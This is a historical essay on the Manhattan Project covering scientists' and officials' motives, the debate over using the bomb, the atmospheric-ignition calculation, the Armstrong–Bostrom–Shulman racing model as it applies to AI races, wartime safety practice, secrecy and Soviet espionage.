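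Rotblat later gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to speak up about the bomb's future once there was peace. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

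Other testimony supports part of this. Richard Feynman, a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. That sounds more like absorption in a deadline than curiosity. Rotblat's claim about the majority is only an impression, formed from conversations with colleagues about their reasons, some before he announced that he was leaving and others much later.

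In a comment on *Are you really in a race?*, a reader called Pablo argues that everyone at Los Alamos had the information Rotblat acted on. They could certainly all see that the European war might end before the bomb was ready, but it is less clear that they all knew what Alsos had found. Bethe and Glenn Seaborg both told the researcher Arjun Makhijani that they had believed Germany was the target until it surrendered. If they expected to bomb a country that was already losing, they had perhaps stopped thinking of the weapon as a deterrent without noticing.

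This objection does not undermine Pablo's larger point that people who have joined a race find it hard to leave when the race turns out to be imaginary. Los Alamos was also still working out the implosion design at Christmas, so losing many physicists then could have delayed the plutonium bomb.

### What the officials wanted

Rotblat's list covers scientists' reasons, but officials decided whether the project continued, and they had their own. One long-standing reason was Japan. When the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb on 5 May 1943, the general view was that a concentration of Japanese warships would be the best target. According to the minutes, this was because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Fear of German science therefore helped make Japan the target. The following month, Bush told Roosevelt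 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use the bomb against the Japanese. In the same document they rejected Bohr's proposals for sharing control of atomic energy. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves later claimed that on 30 December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, Roosevelt had said he was willing to use the bomb on Germany. Wellerstein has found no evidence for this apart from Groves's recollection. Byers reports that several historians have searched the documents and found no systematic planning for using the bomb in Europe.

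The Soviet Union was a motive for at least some officials. Rotblat's story about the dinner rests on one man's memory after 40 years, but it agrees with what Szilárd heard in the spring of 1945 from James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes worried about Soviet control of eastern Europe and thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Groves put a milder version in writing. On 23 April 1945, the day Alsos troops took Haigerloch, he sent Stimson a paper archived as *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). In its paragraph on the project's purpose, Groves did not mention a German bomb. He wrote that the weapon should end the war sooner and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead.

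Byrnes also told Szilárd that the country had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason, and at best a matter of electoral success. Szilárd, who opposed Byrnes, is the only source for the remark, but Groves's worry about reputations is independent evidence of such thinking. It is hard to say how much it mattered. Officials who expected the bomb to shorten the war would have gone ahead anyway, and the money already spent gave them one more reason not to look closely at the alternatives.

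### Attempts to change course

Most of the organised doubt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the scientists had largely finished their work and had time to think. They held seminars and discussions despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. Scientists elsewhere had less opportunity. Ord notes that in 1941 Bush had told them not to discuss or suggest policy at all, and considers this a serious mistake.

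Stimson set up the Interim Committee in the spring of 1945 to advise the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic energy. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton made up its scientific panel. On 1 June, at Byrnes's suggestion, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers writes that historians believe Truman made the decision that day. The Chicago scientists made all three of their attempts to change the decision after that date.

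**The Franck report.** Seven members of the laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, signed a report dated 11 June. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and spoil the chances of international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with a covering note in which, according to Byers, he wrongly complained that the report had left out two considerations in favour of using the bomb.

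The scientific panel replied four days after that note. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduces its finding that its four members could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Ord says they reached this conclusion reluctantly after considering many suggestions. Byers finds it unsurprising, given Compton's views and Oppenheimer's part in choosing targets. The panel addressed whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, but not the Franck report's main concern, which was what would happen after the war.

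**The poll.** In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, ask the Chicago scientists how the country should use the bomb. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time. Each voter put the number of his choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
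|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
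| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The results can be used to support opposing positions. The first two options together give 61% for military action in Japan, while the second and third give 72% for a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Both readings are possible because "military demonstration" could mean a harmless explosion or an attack on a naval base. The section chiefs also chose whom to ask, and about a third of the eligible staff did not vote. Whatever the phrase meant, only 13% wanted to rule out military use in the war, and only 15% were content to leave the matter to military judgement. The 15% figure is evidence against Rotblat's belief that most scientists were indifferent, at least in Chicago.

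On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused them. They also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race. Even they did not demand that he abandon the weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum, another 67 people signed a version at Oak Ridge, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. Ord says it did, however, encourage Groves to act against Szilárd and dismiss many of the signatories.

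### Whether Japan was a sufficient reason

The usual reply to Rotblat is that by 1945 the war with Japan justified the bomb. The United States was planning to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu on 1 November and expected heavy losses. Gosling records that Stimson hoped to avoid the invasion, either by changing the surrender terms or by using the bomb. Groves said in a 1963 interview that a demonstration of the bomb would have lost the advantage of surprise, and that those who wanted one cared less than he did about the lives of American soldiers.

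The project could still serve a purpose after Germany's defeat, because the war with Japan continued and a government with a nearly finished weapon had good reason to ask whether it could help. Historians still dispute whether the bombs were necessary. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, an invasion or Soviet entry into the war. Stimson did not have that study at the time, but some American commanders had told Washington in June 1945 that blockade and conventional bombing could be enough.

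The reply is a weaker defence of the hurry. Against Germany, each month mattered because a rival might finish first. Japan had no prospect of a bomb, and the planned invasion was 12 weeks after Hiroshima, which Byers argues left time to try a demonstration. There were also reasons not to wait, since people were dying in the war every day and the Soviet Union was about to enter it. But these had to be weighed against the arms race that the Franck report predicted. Groves and the under-secretary agreed on 27 March that the race was ending and the work must go on, and their conversation contains no sign that they weighed the two.

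## Safety under time pressure

A government in a hurry may also become careless. With most weapons, a mistake harms the people nearby, but in 1942 some American physicists briefly feared that a single atomic explosion might burn up the atmosphere. People who worry about a race to build AI fear disasters on that scale, and many of them base their reasoning on a small mathematical model published in 2013.

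### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

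A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as the disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

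- staying behind: (1 − e)s
- overtaking: slightly less than s − Δ

Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The follower gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 by staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, so it would gain nothing. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety.

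The formula assumes that each team is right about the other. In a one-sided race, a team applies it to a rival that it has imagined. American officials in 1942 even believed that they were behind, a case covered by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. When the higher score always wins, they show, the follower chooses a safety of (1 − e)Δ/e. At an enmity of 0.8, the two formulas give these results:

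| What a team believes | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival is not racing | 1 | 0% |
| It leads by 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| It leads by 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The two are level | 0 | 100% |
| It trails by 0.2 | 0.05 | 95% |

A team that wrongly thinks it is slightly behind therefore takes a 95% risk of disaster to beat a rival that is not there.

The table also shows how extreme the model is. Two equal teams abandon all precautions and cause the disaster both want to avoid, because in the model even the smallest advantage decides the race and every precaution slows a team by the same amount.

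### What knowing about a rival does

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive the race is. With m = 1, a score 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time, so luck matters more than speed and cutting corners gains little. With m = 6 the same advantage wins 77% of the time. Disaster usually becomes more likely as m rises. It also becomes more likely if the losing team can cause a disaster too, for instance by running its own dangerous tests.

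The two papers differ on how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams take fewer precautions when they learn they are close in capability, and in this example that raises the risk more than learning they are far apart lowers it.

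In the later model, the reassuring effect of open information usually dominates, so open information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes safer at about m = 6. They illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

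In a smaller example, Manhattan Project scientists moved towards a second dangerous weapon because they did not know what Germany was doing. According to Ord, American scientists began to worry in late 1942 that Germany might already have a working pile and could use its radioactive products to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of the leading physicists were so frightened that they started theoretical work on such a weapon themselves. They worked out which isotopes were easiest to make and most readily absorbed by the body, and how best to spread them. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

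However, accurate news would not have calmed both sides. Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their work in 1942 if they had known what the Americans were doing. This fits the models, because the two countries' experiments were then at a similar stage, so the news would have revealed a close race.

Later writers have mostly kept the assumption that racing reduces safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this assumption central to its argument. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which rivals race ahead however large the shared catastrophe might be. In 1942 a few physicists had to decide what to do about a possible catastrophe that would have spared nobody.

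### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. They discussed whether the heat of a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and so make a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding nitrogen enough to continue the reaction. The hydrogen in seawater was a similar worry.

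Oppenheimer took the matter seriously enough to cross the country by train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. By Compton's later account, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. In the terms of the 2013 model, his enmity was below 1, meaning that he thought a German victory would be terrible but not as bad as the disaster.

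Hans Bethe stayed in Berkeley and did the calculation, which he describes in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other strongly, and Bethe found it "incredibly unlikely" that a bomb could force enough of them together. He recalled that Teller quickly accepted this, as did Oppenheimer on his return.

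Emery-Xu and colleagues write instead that Teller privately urged the government to delay the bomb and that the United States pressed on despite his fears. Bethe was defending his own calculation almost 50 years later, but his account is more credible because Teller himself signed the report that set out the full argument. Their 2023 paper is also careless with history elsewhere. It places Einstein's 1947 expression of regret in a letter to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.

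Even so, Bethe's first answer left some uncertainty. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had no experimental basis for ruling out ignition. At Los Alamos, Teller had the theorist Emil Konopinski study the problem further. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had extrapolated further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the newer calculations sound more certain.

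### The argument in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous likely reaction. They then compared the energy the air would gain with the energy it would lose.

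Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei around them and give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air lets these X-rays through, so their energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The calculated loss was larger than the gain at every temperature. It was thousands of times larger at lower temperatures, but the margin shrank as the air grew hotter, and at its smallest the loss was only 1.6 times the gain.

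*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay on the report, explains why this narrow margin was less alarming than it sounds. The margin applied only at a temperature of about 100 billion degrees, whereas a fission bomb heats the air to millions of degrees. The heated region also had to be large, because the fast particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air and would escape a smaller ball of hot air before passing on their energy. The essay estimates that the first test bomb was about 100 million times too weak to heat a ball of that size.

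At the end of LA-602, however, the three physicists wrote that they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

Later work supported them. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure these reactions, and Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that nobody told his team directly why the measurements mattered. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes a computer calculation for a 375-megaton explosion, with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. In the calculation, the reactions in the air died out almost immediately, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

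### The "three in a million" figure

The figure of three in a million for the chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In Buck's version, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out "slightly less". The figure was therefore a limit on the acceptable risk, though many accounts report it as the physicists' estimate of the risk when they went ahead.

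In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure as a probability in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. But shortly after the war, Time had reported him telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely".

There is good reason to doubt that Compton ever gave Buck the number. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. There is also no obvious way to derive such a figure from the physics. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, and contains no probability of ignition.

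People still cite the story in arguments about AI. In a comment on a 2026 petition, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought the bomb might ignite the atmosphere but tested it anyway, and feared that competition with China would lead to similar recklessness. The comparison is unfair to the physicists, who had stopped believing in the danger well before the test. Fermi was joking when he offered, on the day of the test, to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

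### How good the check was

The physicists noticed the danger three years before the test, before the Army had bought any land for a plant. They gave the problem to some of the best scientists in the world, who got the right answer.

Ord credits them for this but criticises the conditions in which they worked. Secrecy ruled out outside review, so a calculation that might have decided the fate of the world received less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people who did it wanted the bomb to work. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the check was thorough enough.

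Bethe could be certain about the physics, but an outsider also had to allow for the possibility that the calculation was wrong. If w is the chance of a serious error and q is the chance of ignition given such an error, then

risk = w × q

Suppose the chance that the calculation is wrong, w, is 1%, and the chance of ignition if it is wrong, q, is one in a thousand. The risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times the limit attributed to Compton, even though ignition is impossible according to the calculation. Reducing w requires a check by a second group that does not share the first group's assumptions.

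Ord's evidence that w was not negligible is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more fuel for fusion. Ord puts the expected yield at 5 megatons, and the bomb released three times as much. President Eisenhower said that the result had "surprised and astonished" the scientists, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

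The designers of Castle Bravo had spent much longer on their calculation than the Berkeley group and knew more about fusion. But they were trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas LA-602 was meant to exaggerate the danger at every step. An error by a factor of three could have eliminated LA-602's narrowest margin of 1.6, but not the factor of 100 million by which the bomb fell short of heating enough air. Castle Bravo is better evidence that experts can leave out a process altogether. Pessimistic assumptions about known reactions offer little protection against a reaction that nobody has considered. LA-602 acknowledges this on its last page.

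Ord suggests two remedies that secrecy would have allowed. One team could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead, and another could have worked on the problem independently. Either would have occupied a few physicists for a few weeks in a project that lasted another three years, so the race does not easily explain why neither was tried.

The Germans apparently did less to investigate this risk. In a passage Ord quotes, Albert Speer recalled that he asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might spread without limit and got no final answer. Speer added that Hitler was not pleased that the earth might become "a glowing star". If Teller's fear had been justified, a German test could have destroyed the world as easily as an American one, so the Americans would have had a strong reason to share their calculation with the enemy.

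### Radiation and accidents

Everyday safety is a better test of whether hurry made people careless, because the project faced real hazards and had to spend resources on precautions. It set up a health division in Chicago in 1942, before it had a working pile. The division adopted the limit for external radiation then accepted in the United States, 0.1 roentgen a day, and the project did not loosen it to save time. Over 300 working days that comes to 30 roentgens, roughly six times what American rules now allow in a year.

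Safe limits for plutonium were harder to set because nobody had experience of its effects. The doctors reasoned from radium, which had killed factory workers who swallowed traces of radium paint while painting watch dials. They set a provisional limit of 5 micrograms in the body and lowered it to 1 microgram in 1945, after animal experiments. To protect workers, doctors also needed a way to estimate how much plutonium their bodies contained, so between 1945 and 1947 they injected it into 18 hospital patients, almost all without informed consent.

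At Hanford, DuPont's engineers put the piles several miles apart on a remote site. Besides the ordinary control rods, each pile had safety rods that would drop in from above and, as a last resort, a supply of neutron-absorbing boron solution. Like the spare fuel channels, these precautions also protected the schedule, since a wrecked pile would have delayed the project by months.

DuPont was less careful with the used fuel. Fuel just out of the reactor contains radioactive iodine-131, half of which decays every eight days, so waiting another 24 days before dissolving the fuel removes seven-eighths of the iodine. In 1945, with Los Alamos waiting for plutonium, DuPont dissolved fuel early at Hanford and released several hundred thousand curies of iodine-131 into the air. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released fewer than 30 curies. People living downwind of Hanford did not learn of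 the releases until 1986.

The two fatal criticality accidents at Los Alamos happened after the race was over. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking neutron-reflecting bricks by hand around a plutonium core when he dropped one onto it. The core briefly went critical, and he died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, holding two halves of a reflector apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand.

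Familiarity with the danger and the lack of an enforced rule explain Slotin's death better than time pressure does, since the wartime race was over by May 1946. Wartime pressure may, however, have taught people to work as he did.

### Where the model fits

The racing model fits the iodine releases best. The managers knew that taking more time would be safer, but they chose speed. Germany was defeated or close to defeat by then, so the pressure came from the war with Japan and the project's own timetable, neither of which requires a rival developer.

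The model fits DuPont's engineering and the ignition check much less well. American leaders feared that they were behind, and in the model a team with that fear gives up nearly all its precautions. Yet they paid for backup systems at Hanford because a serious accident would have slowed them down, and the ignition check took almost no time. The model cannot represent either case because it assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. The project was most careful where an accident would have hurt the project itself, and least careful where the harm fell on outsiders or appeared years later.

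The ignition scare does not test the model's main prediction, that a team under pressure will knowingly accept a risk to everyone. Compton said he would have stopped, but Bethe's answer meant he never had to. If the calculation had shown a small but real chance of ignition, Compton would have had to persuade Bush, Groves and Roosevelt to give up the bomb while they believed Germany was ahead.

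## Secrecy, espionage and how long the American lead lasted

Germany was never ahead, and the closest follower of the United States turned out to be the Soviet Union. The American lead lasted four years and six weeks, from the test in New Mexico to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. A lead lasts until the follower knows that a bomb is possible, knows how to make one, and has the materials and factories it needs, and secrecy can protect only the knowledge.

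### Szilárd's campaign against publication

Leo Szilárd tried to keep work on nuclear chain reactions secret years before anyone knew how to produce one. He thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, applied for a patent in 1934, and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 so that it would stay secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilárd then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

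The discovery of fission made secrecy urgent. In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down what he saw as a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilárd by assuming that one would work.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, to say that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not that anyone wanted to keep it secret. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

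The group at Columbia University had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then outvoted Fermi over whether to publish, and Fermi asked the journal to hold the papers back. At the end of the month Szilárd and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but that journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

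Joliot's team replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilárd explained that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot decided to publish anyway. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5).

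The French had stronger reasons than the news report for rejecting the pact. They expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money to develop it. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

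Weart argues that the April paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office on 24 April, only two days after the paper appeared, so in Germany the March paper or the general excitement about fission may have mattered as much.

### What the later silence kept from Germany

Szilárd had more success in 1940. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since German physicists later rejected graphite.

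Later evidence makes this unlikely. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the Germans do not appear to have noticed. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), a technical study with translations of 13 German reports, stresses that the Americans had very pure petroleum coke from which to make graphite. Knowing Fermi's figure would not have given the Germans this coke. At most, it might have persuaded the German army, which had balked at the cost of purer graphite, that purification was worth paying for.

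The secret also hindered the Allies. Members of Joliot's team who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them instead of pursuing graphite.

In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilárd a paper predicting that a pile would produce the element later named plutonium. Turner had missed its main advantage, that chemists could separate it from uranium. Szilárd saw this at once and persuaded him to delay publication. But Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had not connected their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, with bombs, so they published it on 15 June. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a pile would produce a new explosive. Suppressing Turner's paper therefore gained two months at most against Germany.

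Keeping Turner's paper secret may have helped more against the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists overlooked the neptunium paper and learned about plutonium from spies in 1943. They might have overlooked Turner's paper too, but it explained the connection to a bomb, which the neptunium paper did not.

Protests against the neptunium paper, some of them from Britain, helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system of censorship. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest among a few researchers, with a promise to publish them later under their original dates. Physicists were running this system themselves well over a year before the United States entered the war.

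Katja Grace studied Szilárd's secrecy efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her study, the secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events could have gone. It may not have made much difference in practice, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This assessment seems fair, since nobody in 1940 could have known that Germany would not try to build a bomb, and withholding a few papers required little sacrifice.

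### Compartmentalisation

Leslie Groves compartmentalised the Manhattan Project, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. This may have helped keep the work secret from Germany, whose spies seem to have learned very little. Its main drawback was that it made American decision-making worse.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that control over information gave Groves influence far beyond his original job of building plants. He could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence.

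American officials and scientists disagreed about how long their country's lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves expected a much longer monopoly. He believed that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore, and in 1948 he compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Secrecy rules prevented Bush, Conant and Szilárd from challenging him effectively, and President Truman accepted his view. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

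Military planners did not know how many bombs they had. In January 1946 one committee picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed a supply of 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven.

### How secrecy gave information away

According to Ord, Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. Ord dates this to 1940, which seems early, because Breit's committee only began work that summer. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who suspected a Western programme, urged Stalin to start research.

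American officials had been wrong to treat German silence as a sign of a bomb, but the Soviets had good reason to infer from American silence that the Americans were working on one. They had seen particular people publish on fission and then stop at about the same time, which is more specific than a general lack of news. Ord is unsure whether the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this signal.

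The government released the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the project on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wanted it published to justify the expense and to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. It described isotope separation, piles and plutonium but left out implosion. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, the xenon problem that had stopped the first pile at Hanford, but Groves had it removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

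Zaidi and Dafoe call the Smyth report especially helpful to the Soviet project, which printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use, because Soviet spies had already supplied most of the contents. Both could be partly right, because intelligence reports can be mistaken or planted, and an official American account that agreed with them was useful even where it contained nothing new.

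The most important secret was that a bomb could be built at all, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Until then, any government that started a programme risked spending a fortune on something that might not work. If it put the chance of success at 10%, the bomb had to be worth more than ten times its cost to justify the programme. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway dates Stalin's crash programme to August 1945.

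### What Soviet spies delivered

The Soviet Union already had large spy networks abroad before the war, and many of its agents were communists who took no money. From 1941 it was also an ally of Britain and the United States. The United States openly shipped it vast quantities of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officers called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out from the airfield used for Lend-Lease shipments. When Moscow officially requested a kilogram of purified uranium, the Americans sent uranium that they had deliberately left impure.

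John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave Soviet intelligence its first major success in September 1941. He passed on a summary of the MAUD Committee's report at about the time American scientists were learning its contents. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had found refuge in Britain and also spied for the Soviet Union, joined the British project in May 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from August 1944. Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, offered the Soviets a description of the implosion bomb in October 1944, the month he turned 19.

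Setting Ord's dates for the Soviet side against the Allied dates shows how quickly the main ideas leaked:

| Idea | Allied date | Soviet date and probable source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is practicable | July 1941 | September 1941, Cairncross | 2 months |
| A pile can run on natural uranium | December 1942 | March 1943, possibly Fuchs | 3 months |
| A pile makes plutonium, which can power a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943, possibly Fuchs | 34 months |
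| Implosion could detonate plutonium | Mid-1943 | October 1944, Hall | About 15 months |
| Detailed design of the implosion bomb | February 1945 | October 1945, Fuchs | 8 months |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Ord also writes that the Soviets learned in March 1945, five months after Hall's delivery, that implosion could be useful. Hall's material may have taken that long to reach the scientists.

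Other agents supplied details. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, described the explosive lenses and the initiator, the device at the centre of the bomb that supplies the first neutrons. George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, also reported on initiators, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May, working in Canada, handed over samples of separated uranium. Older accounts add a physicist code-named Perseus, but most researchers now think Soviet intelligence invented him. One Soviet source put the total material passed at 10,000 typed pages.

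Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviets usually range from one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because they learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from the Smyth report in August 1945. That reasoning assumes they could make full use of the early warning. In 1943 the Soviet project had about twenty physicists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, when a graphite pile needed about 50 tonnes. Until 1945 it probably lacked uranium more than it lacked ideas, so the lower estimate seems safer for plutonium. Obtaining the implosion design may have saved more time, since the Americans had needed hundreds of experiments to develop it.

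If estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years are right, it would otherwise have tested its first bomb between the summers of 1950 and 1951, and the American lead would have lasted five or six years instead of four.

Denying the Soviets raw material did not work for long either. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but lower-grade ore is common. Soviet troops also found uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, thought this uranium brought forward the first Soviet plutonium-producing pile by about a year, which matches the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying.

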